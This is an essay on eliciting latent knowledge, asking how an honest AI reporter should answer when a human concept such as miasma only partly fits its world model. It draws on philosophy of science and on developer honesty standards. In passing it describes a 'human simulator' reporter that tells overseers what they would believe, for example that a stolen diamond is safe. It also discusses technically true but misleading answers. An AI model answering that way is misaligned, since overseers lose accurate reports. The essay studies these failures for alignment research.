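# How an honest AI should answer when a human concept only partly fits its world model

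## The problem: a question whose concept does not fit the AI's model

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. An AI that predicts the world well uses an internal representation, its world model, whose variables may not match the concepts in people's questions. Often they match well enough for the AI to compute an answer, but one part of a human concept may match something in the AI's better model while another part matches nothing. What an honest AI should say in that case is partly a question about training and partly one for the philosophy of science, which has long studied what happens to old concepts when a better theory replaces an old one.

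### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example. In the example, an AI operates the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions they will approve. But a plan can get approval by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, because the footage looks fine and the plan is too complicated for people to follow step by step.

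But the predictor can only get that footage right if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. So engineers attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in scenes where nobody can tell.

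Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that would both pass this training. Suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark which variables depend on which. A direct translator computes the values of the person's nodes from the values the predictor has worked out for its own. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. When a robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The two give identical answers on the training scenes as long as people label those scenes correctly. If people mislabel some, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

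A direct translator needs something to translate from, and it has that in the easiest case Christiano and colleagues work through. The person's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each point (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that point. A short loop can translate between them by going through the points, finding the diamond, and looking up which of the person's options that point falls under. In symbols, let m(p) be what the predictor places at point p, and R(p) the option a person would assign to p. The answer is R(p) for the point p at which m(p) = diamond.

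This is already an ontology mismatch, a difference between the variables an AI uses to model the world and the concepts humans use. It is harmless because every state of the predictor's grid determines the person's answer, and whatever the person infers from that answer (for example, that a search of the robber's pack will turn up the diamond) also holds in the predictor's model. It stays harmless only while "diamond" is one of the things the predictor can place at a point. If the grid contains only atoms, the loop also needs a rule for which arrangements of carbon count as the diamond, and if a thief grinds the stone to powder, it isn't obvious whether the powder should count.

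Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be worse than this. They describe people who think in terms of rigid bodies while the AI thinks in terms of atoms and empty space, though they doubt that a physical mismatch that deep is likely. They also describe an AI that predicts how a society will develop from principles about memes, without ever representing what any individual believes. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and might not seem like abstractions to a person at all. In the worst case, the net that predicts best no longer contains the familiar nodes.

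*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still expects each node in the person's net to correspond to some function of the predictor's net. It is limited to narrow elicitation, which means seeking honest answers only to questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. The restriction makes sense for finding training failures, since a reporter that calls a stolen diamond safe is wrong on any theory of concepts. But it excludes cases where a person who knew every fact would still be unsure whether the word applies.

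### What becomes of old concepts

Philosophers of science have long studied how one set of concepts maps onto another, a topic they call reduction. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 model is still the usual starting point, held that an older theory reduces to a newer one when the older laws follow logically from the newer. This derivation cannot start when the older theory contains terms that the newer one lacks, as it often does. Nagel therefore called for bridge laws, statements that tie each such term to something in the newer theory's vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* calls his two conditions connectability (bridge laws exist for the missing terms) and derivability (the old laws follow from the new laws, the bridge laws and some auxiliary assumptions). The functions inside a direct translator serve as bridge laws, and the loop over positions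 is a simple example.

Temperature in a gas is the textbook success. Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, retell it as a match between two equations. Treat the gas as n molecules bouncing around a container under Newton's laws, and its pressure P and volume V obey

PV = (2n/3) × (mv²/2),

where mv²/2 is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. The older gas law was

PV = μRT,

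where μ is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature. The left-hand sides are the same, so for a given amount of gas T must be proportional to the average kinetic energy. That energy also turned out to have all the causal properties that people had credited to temperature.

A concept role is the set of causes, effects and inferences that people attach to a concept. A machine approximant is the variable, or function of variables, in the AI's world model that comes closest to filling that role. For the temperature of a gas, the approximant fills the whole role. An AI that tracks only the gas's molecules can answer "How hot is it?" by averaging their kinetic energies and rescaling, and the questioner loses nothing if the answer leaves out the molecules.

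The words "in a gas" matter, however, because the philosopher Lawrence Sklar has argued that different physical properties realise temperature in different systems, in which case no single bridge law covers them all. A possible reply is to reduce the concept locally, identifying it within each kind of system with whatever fills its role there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* credits this strategy to David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim. A reporter could likewise use one function for gases and another for a different kind of system.

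Few historical cases are even this clean. Nagel's model example was the derivation of Galileo's law of falling bodies from Newton's theory, and strictly speaking it fails. Galileo's law says that a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration, while Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases as the body falls. The increase is only about three parts in a hundred thousand over a hundred-metre drop, but the two statements still contradict each other, so neither can be validly derived from the other. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory instead. The corrected version has to resemble the original closely, predict better in almost all cases, and show why the original was wrong but still worked as well as it did.

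Correction can split a concept into several. Endicott, in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, recounts Schaffner's example of the gene. Until the late 1950s, biologists typically defined the gene in three ways: as the smallest segment of a chromosome that could mutate, as the smallest that could recombine with its partner, and as the section responsible for a unit of character. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA, the first two shorter than the third. Geneticists came to call them mutons, recons and cistrons, and only the cistron had roughly the role of Mendel's gene. A biologist who asked in 1950 how long a certain gene was didn't know that the question had several correct answers.

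Newtonian mass is another case of what may be called approximate reduction, in which a machine approximant fills most of a concept role, or fills it only within limits. If all speeds are far below that of light, special relativity yields laws of motion that no experiment can tell from Newton's. Yet as Churchland and Churchland present the change, mass was for Newton a property that a body simply has, and in relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. At the speed of the earth in its orbit the two notions differ by about five parts in a billion. At six tenths of the speed of light they differ by a quarter, and "What is its mass?" has no single answer until someone names a frame. (Many physicists now reserve "mass" for rest mass, which is the same in every frame. They would do better to run the example on length, which Churchland and Churchland also list.)

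Other concepts are dropped altogether. Earlier chemists thought that a burning body gave off a spirit-like substance called phlogiston, but Lavoisier's chemistry had no place for it. Endicott quotes Paul Churchland as saying that reduction may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between". Churchland and Churchland place all these examples on one spectrum. At one end the old theory's ontology survives under a new description, in the middle it survives much altered, and at the far end the new theory replaces it.

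John Bickle, who works in the same tradition, analyses the middle cases property by property. Some of the old properties keep a link to the new theory, and scientists abandon the rest, concluding that nothing has them. Endicott objects that the spectrum leaves out concepts that resist reduction as kinds even though each instance is identical with something physical. Pain would be one if human pain and octopus pain share no physical mechanism. A reporter would then have to recognise every instance of such a concept without a single formula for it.

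### Three replies to one question

Miasma falls in Bickle's middle ground. Well into the nineteenth century, orthodox opinion blamed disease on miasma, a bad air that rose from filth and decay. The physician John Snow proposed that polluted water caused cholera, but officials had not accepted his hypothesis when he died in 1858. *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, describes how London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, helped to change their minds.

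Germ theory eventually displaced miasma, and only part of the concept role survived. Something in people's shared surroundings often does make them fall ill together, but no vapour from rotting matter causes cholera or influenza, and the smell was not itself the disease. According to Social Science Space's *There's Something in the Air, Part 2* (2024), writers on miasma meant something very different from infective particles moving on air currents, so treating miasma as an early name for airborne germs does not save the whole concept. Miasma is therefore a case of partial elimination, in which nothing in the better world model fills important parts of the concept role.

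Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses answering people who believe in miasma, after ten people fall ill at a party. To add detail, suppose one guest arrived with influenza, the others caught it from her in a closed room, and the AI's world model represents this correctly. The host asks, "Was there miasma at the party?"

The reporter could reply, "Yes." This is an approximate answer, computed from the machine approximant, which here is something like "a shared cause of illness in the room". The reporter gives it in the host's words without warning that it is approximate.

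The AI could reply, "Yes, in the sense that something in the room made your guests ill together. But one of them brought it in and breathed it out, and it did not come from filth or bad smells." This is a flagged answer, meaning an approximate answer that also states where the human concept and the machine approximant differ.

Or it could reply, "There is no such thing as miasma, so I can't answer yes or no." This is a no-referent answer, in which the reporter treats the concept as corresponding to nothing, and so the question as having no direct answer.

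All three replies draw on the same world model, and none of them is mistaken about the virus. A human simulator would also reply "yes", but because of the ten sick guests and the host's own theory of disease. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes" in a case like this, though they consider the question more one for philosophy than for machine learning. The choice between the replies becomes harder as the concept fits the model less well. With temperature it would be fairly easy, because a flag would only add unrequested physics, and "there is no such thing as temperature" would be false.

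### A definition of honesty, and where it stops

A precise definition of honesty might settle the choice between replies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) offers one, though its main results concern the limits of training by feedback. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the objective that training rewards. One diagram, M*, describes the environment as it is, and another, Mᴬ, describes it as the agent believes it to be. A question is about a variable Y, and an answer gives a value y for it.

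The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

Prᴬ(Y = y | observations) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ of Y.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If he calls a player offside on their word and they are wrong, his call is honest but untrue.

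The formula has a meaning only if Y is a variable in the agent's own model. Friedl and colleagues assume that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. Without the assumption, Mᴬ might contain no variable for miasma. Then neither Prᴬ(Y = "yes") nor Prᴬ(Y = "no") has a value, so the definition cannot class either reply as honest or dishonest. It cannot class the flagged answer or the no-referent answer either, because in this framework an answer is a value of the variable, and neither of them is only a value. Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty would mean for a variable that maps to nothing in one's world model, but they leave the question open.

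Asking for probabilities does not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues note that a question about Y could also be a request for the agent's credence in each value, or for its expected value, and that the definition of honesty would change accordingly. But both readings still need a Y for the agent to have credences about. And a reporter that replied "50 per cent" to signal that the concept fits badly would mislead the host in a new way, because the AI has no doubt about what happened at the party.

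A more promising repair is to replace Y with the machine approximant. Let f be a function of variables that the agent does have. An answer then counts as honest if it gives the most probable value of f. For the diamond, f is the loop over positions, and for the gas it is the rescaled average energy. For the party there are at least two candidates. Let f₁ be true if something in the shared surroundings made the guests ill, and let f₂ be true if a vapour from decaying matter did. An AI that is 97 per cent sure that the virus caused all the illness must give f₁ a probability of at least 0.97 and f₂ a probability of at most 0.03. So the honest answer is "yes" if the host's question is about f₁ and "no" if it is about f₂. The host never had a reason to choose between them, because he believed that they always went together. Better evidence about the party would push the two probabilities further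 apart, but it would not show which function the host had asked about.

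## Answering with the nearest machine approximant

A host whose ten guests fell ill wants to know whether something about the party made them sick or the cause was unrelated, and he calls that something "miasma". If a reporter answers in terms of miasma, the host learns whether his explanation is roughly right, and he can use the answer without learning germ theory. This is the basic argument for giving the approximate answer. Christiano and colleagues develop it in an appendix on narrow elicitation, mostly through border cases where the correct answer is unclear.

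### Four border cases

Suppose an AI models the world as fundamental fields, in which nothing stays the same for a minute, and a person asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Christiano and colleagues still want the AI to answer "yes". The person explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by supposing that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it, and that explanation is sound. But if someone had replaced the chair with a lookalike at 7:05, it would look the same because somebody chose it to match, and an AI that said nothing had happened would be plainly wrong. The AI would also be wrong to say this if someone had replaced the chair one small piece at a time, although people could then argue about whether it was still the same chair. The AI doesn't have to settle that argument as long as it distinguishes between these histories.

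In their next case, Bob has tiny machines in his neurons. Alice asks him for a random number between one and ten, and he says "seven" because the machines nudged an electrical field in his brain. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since people never had a more detailed one that the machines could make false. Then Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, that he learned it and is recalling it. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain, and a machine computes the answer and drives his neurons so that he says it, then "because he learned it in school" is false.

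In the miasma case, they lean towards "yes" because something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma, and that thing should be called "miasma". They contrast this with a bioterrorist who gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The host sees the same ten sick people and may draw the same conclusion, but here the reporter should not attribute the illness to miasma, because the poisoner has reproduced the usual pattern only "by coincidence".

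The poisoner example also shows that "a shared cause of illness in the room" is too loose as a machine approximant, because it would be true of poison in the punch. A better one is the process that ordinarily makes people who share a room fall ill together. If that process was at work, the host can expect some of what he expects of miasma, such as that people who stayed away will be well and that a stuffy room is worse than an airy one. He can't expect these things if a poisoner was working from a list of victims, because the poisoner could have reached the same people at home.

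The last case is a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch on a plate. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to describe how it got there, since growing on a plant and being assembled by an alien process are very different explanations. They don't ask the reporter to settle whether it is really a strawberry, because it is unclear which patterns of atoms count as one.

The same rule applies to all four cases. The reporter keeps the human's word when the real cause supports the explanation the human attaches to that word, even if the AI describes the cause in terms the human has never heard of.

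Christiano and colleagues also describe a toy world in which the rule works without any vagueness, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The imaginary people in it see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they sort what they see into a few kinds of object. One kind, D, has five cells and moves diagonally. These people believe that a disordered region gives off a D on 2 per cent of steps, which can't be literally true, since the rules of the game involve no chance. The direct translator treats a question about a D as a question about the matching pattern of cells. To find the probability that a D is at some place at some time, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern is there at that time. People can therefore get correct answers about where a D is even if they are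 wrong about how it forms.

### Whether this is enough for safety

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare keeping people safe to keeping the diamond in the vault. If AI systems can protect people and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. The appendices include a proposal for delegating decisions in this way. They argue that nobody needs answers about borderline cases in a future that is going well, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

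Suppose the cameras show people leading normal lives. The obvious explanation is that they are, but the footage could also come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, or show automata or actors trained to look happy. Any of these would look normal only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. Under this approach, the reporter only has to reveal that the obvious explanation is false. It need not explain the true one, and Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance". The reporter can therefore warn people of a disaster even if they don't understand the technology behind it, which is an advantage over any policy that depends on teaching them new concepts.

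However, the premise about borderline cases is too strong. Hospitals already have patients whose hearts beat on a ventilator after their brains have died, without any tampering. The argument also relies on people noticing when a question has become ambiguous, and an approximate answer gives them no sign of it. A reporter that answers "Are they alive?" from the nearest variable in its model could keep answering "yes" as the cases drift further from what the questioner had in mind. So the safety argument depends on people also asking about causes, as the chair and strawberry cases suggest they should.

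Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling example of a training method failing, because people's model of miasma isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. Their argument therefore doesn't rest on miasma, and they leave the question of what the reporter should say about it to philosophy.

### Finding what fills a role

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a solution to that problem that lets a word name something its users have partly misdescribed. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces it with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The detective describes what they did without saying who they are. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. These descriptions are enough to give the three names a meaning. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard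 did all these things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

For the general case, take everything a theory says about some term t and replace t with a blank, giving T[x]. The term t then names the one thing of which T[x] is true. If a better theory contains something, N, that fits the description, an identity follows:

t = the thing that satisfies T[x] (from the meaning of t)

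N = the thing that satisfies T[x] (from the better theory)

Therefore t = N.

Nagel's bridge laws were extra assumptions that someone had to add to the new theory, but Lewis derives them, so nobody chooses them for convenience. This greatly strengthens the case for the approximate answer. If Lewis is right, a reporter that computes "temperature" from kinetic energies gives an answer that is true in the questioner's own sense of the word, rather than a simplification for a lay audience.

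Now suppose the detective got one small detail wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17. Then nobody did everything in the story. Lewis holds that the names still refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting it, provided there is a unique nearest candidate and it is near enough. He thought this was usual in science, where theories are often nearly true of something but rarely exactly true. His earlier paper, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), gives the opposite example of "phlogiston", which names nothing because nothing comes close to fitting phlogiston theory.

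Nobody has written out a theory that defines our everyday concepts, so Lewis proposes collecting the platitudes about them, the things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, and looking for whatever satisfies most of them. A few platitudes can then be wrong without doing harm, but he allows that some might be so important that nothing could fail them and still count. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), Lewis calls things that fill a role imperfectly "imperfect deservers of the name", which may still deserve it well enough. He adds that "compromise has its limits". If a theory implied that colours go away whenever nobody is looking, he would doubt that it was about colours at all.

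The more people believe about a thing, the more likely it is that nothing fits their beliefs, and the less likely that several things fit equally well. A host who meant by "miasma" only "whatever makes people in a room ill together" would almost certainly be referring to something. Orthodox Victorians believed much more about miasma, so their word was more likely to refer to nothing.

### Scoring miasma

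Lewis gives no way to measure "near enough". As a constructed example of such a measure, suppose miasma's role has four clauses, each weighted by importance, and the weights add up to 1. A candidate's score is the total weight of the clauses it satisfies.

| Clause | Weight | Germs | Odour compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes people in the same place ill together | 0.4 | yes | no |
| It is invisible | 0.1 | yes | yes |
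| It comes from rotting matter | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Removing the smell removes the illness | 0.3 | no | no |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Germs win, and the host's "miasma" refers to them if 0.5 is near enough. The clauses have to be general statements about what usually happens. If they were only about one evening, an invisible poison in the punch would also score 0.5, and the reporter would be back to calling the poisoner's work miasma. (Lewis's platitudes are general in this way, since they concern what tends to cause what.)

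Changing the weights can change the winner. If a sanitary inspector thinks of miasma mainly as the stuff that rises from filth, he might give 0.4 to the origin in rot and 0.2 to shared illness, and leave the other two weights alone. Odour compounds would then score 0.5 and germs 0.3. Germs win exactly when shared illness has more weight than the origin in rot, because both candidates are invisible and both fail the clause about the smell. But the weight on the smell does affect whether even the winner is near enough. If it were 0.6, no candidate in the table could score more than 0.4.

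If shared illness and origin in rot each had a weight of 0.3, the two candidates would tie at 0.4. Lewis's early view was that the word names nothing in a tie. He also held that a term names nothing when several things fit its theory perfectly, but he later dropped that suggestion, according to the blog post *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*.

Even with the original weights, the "yes" in the table is less secure than it looks. Germs satisfy two of the four clauses, which isn't most of them, and their score is exactly 0.5. Moving 0.05 of weight from shared illness to the smell would put them below half, and nobody knows how to measure a person's concept that precisely. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about such definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to them. If so, there may be no fact about what "miasma" refers to.

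A defender of the approximate answer can reply that the purpose of the question determines how much each clause counts. The host wants to explain ten cases of illness, so the clause about shared illness should count for most. The border cases support this, because in each of them whether the word applies depends on what supports the human's explanation. This is a good reply when the reporter knows why the question is being asked. But if the inspector asks the same question about the same party to decide whether to have a cesspit emptied, the origin in rot matters more to him, and "yes" is a bad answer.

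### Translating many concepts at once

So far the reporter has looked for one approximant at a time. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a single map that would translate all the features people care about. They want to learn people's values from their ratings of what an AI does, when the people may misunderstand what it did. In their mathematics, λ(ξ) is a list of numbers that gives the strength of each human feature in a course of events ξ. The AI has its own, usually longer, list λ̂(ξ), which could be the internal activations of a large neural network. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ such that

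Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ.

Each human feature is then a weighted sum of the AI's features. For example, suppose the AI has one feature for each point in space, equal to 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. The row of Ψ for "inside the SmartVault" has a 1 for each point inside the vault and a 0 for each point outside. The sum is therefore 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise.

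Lang and Forré have some reason to expect linear maps to work. They cite research in which large models represent human concepts linearly, and they point to sparse autoencoders, which map a network's activations linearly to features people can interpret. They only need Ψ to exist, so nobody has to write it down.

A separate function, ε, gives the strength that a person believes each feature has after seeing an observation. In one example, computer code is described by four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. A block of code is valid but has a vulnerability, so its true description is (1, 0, 0, 1). A reviewer misses the vulnerability and believes the description is (0, 0, 0, 1). A direct translator would report the true description, while a human simulator would report the reviewer's.

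The same example contains a problem that even a perfect translation Ψ can't solve. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any of the code she rates, her ratings don't show how much she minds vulnerabilities. A scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities would fit her ratings just as well as the true rule. Adding a block in which she does notice one removes the ambiguity.

Lang and Forré assume that Ψ is exact if the AI is capable enough. They illustrate why capability matters with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. An AI can't translate its knowledge into the human feature "this conjecture is true" unless it can work out whether the conjecture is true. But capability helps only where the AI lacks knowledge. The AI at the party already knows everything relevant about the virus, so a more capable one would be no closer to knowing how much miasma there was. The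 equation for Ψ assumes that λ(ξ) has a definite value in every case, but it may not have one for miasma.

Even a perfectly definite human feature may have no exact linear translation. Let x₁ be 1 if a contagious illness is present and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if there is rotting filth nearby and 0 otherwise. Suppose "miasma" means that both are present. If all four combinations are equally common, the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error, allowing a constant term, is

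½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼,

which is off by a quarter in every case. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of their theory to future work, so they give no bound on errors like this or on their consequences.

A small error on familiar cases wouldn't settle the matter anyway. Suppose the only cases people have labelled are slums with both contagion and filth, which they call miasmatic, and clean houses with neither, which they don't. For any number a, the map

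a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

reproduces every label perfectly. Now influenza breaks out in a clean house, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the map returns a. The labels leave a completely open. It could be 1, 0 or anything between, and it plays the same part here as the weights did in the scoring example. The engineers would see no error in training whichever value they ended up with.

### Outside the range of agreement

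The main objection to approximate answers is that they don't state the range in which the concept and its approximant agree, so they can mislead anyone who relies on them outside it. The host hears that there was miasma, has the rubbish carted away, burns some incense and invites the same guests next week. Cleaning up because of a false theory sometimes does good, as the history of sanitation shows, but incense won't stop influenza. The reporter told him something useful about the first party but let him wrongly conclude that the second would be safe.

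People already live with some limits of this kind. Lewis considers a book with a green cover. It looks green at noon, on a cloudy afternoon and under an ordinary light bulb, but sodium vapour light causes colour illusions. If somebody asks what colour the book is, "green" is a true answer, but it won't help her find the book in a car park lit by sodium lamps.

How much a limit matters depends on the size of the disagreement. One of Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for a clear failure is that the reporter's answer is very different from the better one. For a quantity, the gap must be large relative to any uncertainty about the quantity and any ambiguity in its definition. By that standard, a reporter can ignore relativity when someone asks for the mass of a body moving at the earth's orbital speed, but not when the body is moving at six tenths of the speed of light.

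When a concept becomes unclear, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people trace the causes further back. If it's ambiguous whether the object on the plate is a strawberry, people can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant. If it's also ambiguous what counts as a strawberry plant, they can ask whether the plant grew from the seed of an earlier one. Eventually they reach a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual and was clearly a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the fruit from atoms, the answer to the first question is no, because the fruit didn't come from a plant.

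The host could similarly ask, "Did the miasma come from the rubbish?" and be told "No", then ask, "Did one of the guests bring it?" and be told "Yes". These answers are clear, use his own words, and would save him from buying incense. But he believes that miasma always comes from filth, so he is unlikely to think of asking whether a guest brought it.

The reply also doesn't address a difference between the two concepts. "Strawberry" fits ordinary strawberries and becomes unclear only when an AI starts building them. "Miasma" never fitted, and the host won't find any past outbreak in which a vapour from filth gave people influenza. Tracing causes back therefore works for concepts that were sound in familiar conditions and are now applied in unfamiliar ones. Most of the concepts in the safety argument seem to be like this, including being alive, being in the room and being the same person as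 yesterday. For those, the approximate answer holds up well if people keep asking about causes.

People can still reach a point where they don't know what to ask. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants there to be more paperclips in the world. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He finds nothing wrong when he looks back over how he came to that view. Narrow elicitation won't help him, because it can't distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing him with the versions of himself who happened to see other advertisements, almost none of whom care for paperclips. They describe this as their current best guess and expect it to be difficult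 to make precise.

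## Answering and flagging the mismatch

The "yes" that led the host to buy incense was not a lie, because something at the party did make his guests ill together, which is part of what he meant by "miasma". But he also wrongly concluded that the rubbish was to blame. An AI that understood him could have predicted this mistake and prevented it with one more sentence. The case for flagging the mismatch is that an honest speaker is responsible for the false beliefs she can foresee her words producing, even if the words are true.

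### Misleading without lying

On the usual account, a liar says something she believes to be false. Someone who misleads may say only true things and leave the listener to draw the false conclusion. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is in general no better than lying, though many people consider it less wrong. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he has put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says that he hasn't, but his careful wording doesn't excuse him.

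George intends the harm and a reporter might not, so they may not be equally to blame. But Frieda and the host are in much the same position, because each needed to know what was safe and got a true answer that pointed to the wrong decision.

The philosopher Andreas Stokke argues in *Lying and Insincerity* (2018) that whether a sentence is a lie or merely misleading depends on which question the speakers are trying to settle. The answer "yes, there was miasma" is true and at worst misleading if the host wants to know whether his guests' illnesses had a shared source. It comes close to a lie if the sanitary inspector wants to know whether the cesspit caused them, because he will take it to mean that the cesspit was the cause.

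An AI that doesn't know which of two questions it is answering can't be sure that its short reply is true in the sense the person meant. Flagging the mismatch removes that risk. For example, "Something in the room made them ill together, but it didn't come from filth" is true whichever question the person had in mind.

### What the developers require

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish the standards they want their models to meet. *Claude's Constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith and released by Anthropic in January 2026, asks for more honesty than most people expect of each other, and rules out even white lies, such as pretending to like a present. It says Claude should never try to create a false impression, including through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature".

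They also distinguish a strong duty not to deceive people from a weak duty to volunteer information. Other considerations can outweigh the weak duty, such as the information not being useful enough to include.

Which duty requires the flag depends on what the AI expects to happen. An AI that answers "yes" to keep the host believing in bad air is deceiving him. If it never considers what he will conclude, it has at most neglected the weak duty. The case is harder if the AI foresees that he will buy incense and stays silent. It isn't trying to make him buy any, so on a strict reading it isn't deceiving him. But it is relying on a technically true answer that it knows he will misunderstand, which looks much more like deception than like leaving out a detail.

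Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2026, a model should be truthful about its own knowledge and actions and open about its doubts. The October 2025 version addressed the hard case more directly, counting as "lying by omission" any deliberate withholding of information that "would materially change the user’s understanding of the truth" (OpenAI, 2025). By that definition, the AI that foresees the incense is lying, whatever its intention.

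One example in the 2025 version is close to an ontology mismatch. A developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI disapproves of replying only that it is about 150 million kilometres away, because leaving out the conflict misleads the user. In the approved reply, the assistant first says that it can't answer in miles. An approximate answer also substitutes something for what the person asked about, but the host would find this harder to spot than a switch to kilometres because the answer uses his own word.

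OpenAI revised its guidance on false and unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the October changes and found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which include questions whose concept is half right.

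### Answers inside a framework

Both companies let their models say things they don't believe under some conditions. Askell and Carlsmith use the example of tarot. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain it without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. This isn't deceptive, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot reading, and the person can still ask what Claude thinks of it. (They want more care with questions about alternative medicine, though mostly because of the possible harm.)

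The approximate answer doesn't qualify just because the host asks in the language of miasma theory and the AI replies in it. Someone who asks about a tarot card usually knows she is asking about a practice that plenty of people doubt, but the host thinks he is asking about the air in his dining room. He is free to ask what the AI really thinks of miasma, but he won't think to do so if it has never occurred to him that the theory could be doubted.

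The AI also arrives at the two answers differently. When it explains the card, it reports what tarot readers believe. Doing the same for the party would mean reporting what a believer in miasma would conclude, and if the dining room was spotless and odorless, he might well conclude that there was no miasma. The approximate answer is still "yes" because the AI bases it on the virus. The tarot rule doesn't cover this answer, because it uses a term from miasma theory to state a conclusion from germ theory, and a careful adherent of either theory would refuse to say it.

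When a historian asks whether a doctor in 1850 would have blamed miasma for the outbreak, miasma theory is part of the question, and the AI should reason as the doctor would.

OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025 for a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, because he has no reasonable expectation of truth. The host does expect the truth. In another example, a user begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" In the approved reply, the assistant mentions that some people believe this, gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user wants to know. So a theory doesn't become an agreed framework for the conversation just because one person talks as if it were true.

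### What a useful flag contains

Suppose the reporter tells the host, "Yes, there was miasma, although this is an outdated term that may not match modern scientific understanding." The caveat doesn't help the host decide whether to buy incense, and it is so general that the reporter could attach it to an answer about phlogiston.

The AI could instead reply, "Yes, in the sense that something in the room made your guests ill together. But it came from one guest's breath. Clearing away the rubbish or burning incense won't protect anyone next week. Opening the windows will help somewhat, and keeping her at home until she is well will help much more." He would then know which inferences from "miasma" would fail next week and roughly how much each precaution would help.

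After hearing the plain answer, a person may still predict some situations differently from the AI's world model. A useful flag describes those situations and how large the differences are. From a blanket disclaimer, the person learns only that there is at least one such situation.

For some concepts the AI can give the gap exactly. A student asks how long a one-metre rod is as it flies past her at six tenths of the speed of light. In special relativity, a rod of length L₀ at rest has the length

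L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²)

for someone it passes at speed v, where c is the speed of light. Here L is 80 centimetres. "One metre, although length is relative" would leave the student no wiser. A useful reply would be: "One metre to someone travelling with it, and 80 centimetres to you. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, you'd be out by about five billionths of a metre." She now knows when she can go on using her old concept of length, which for most people is always.

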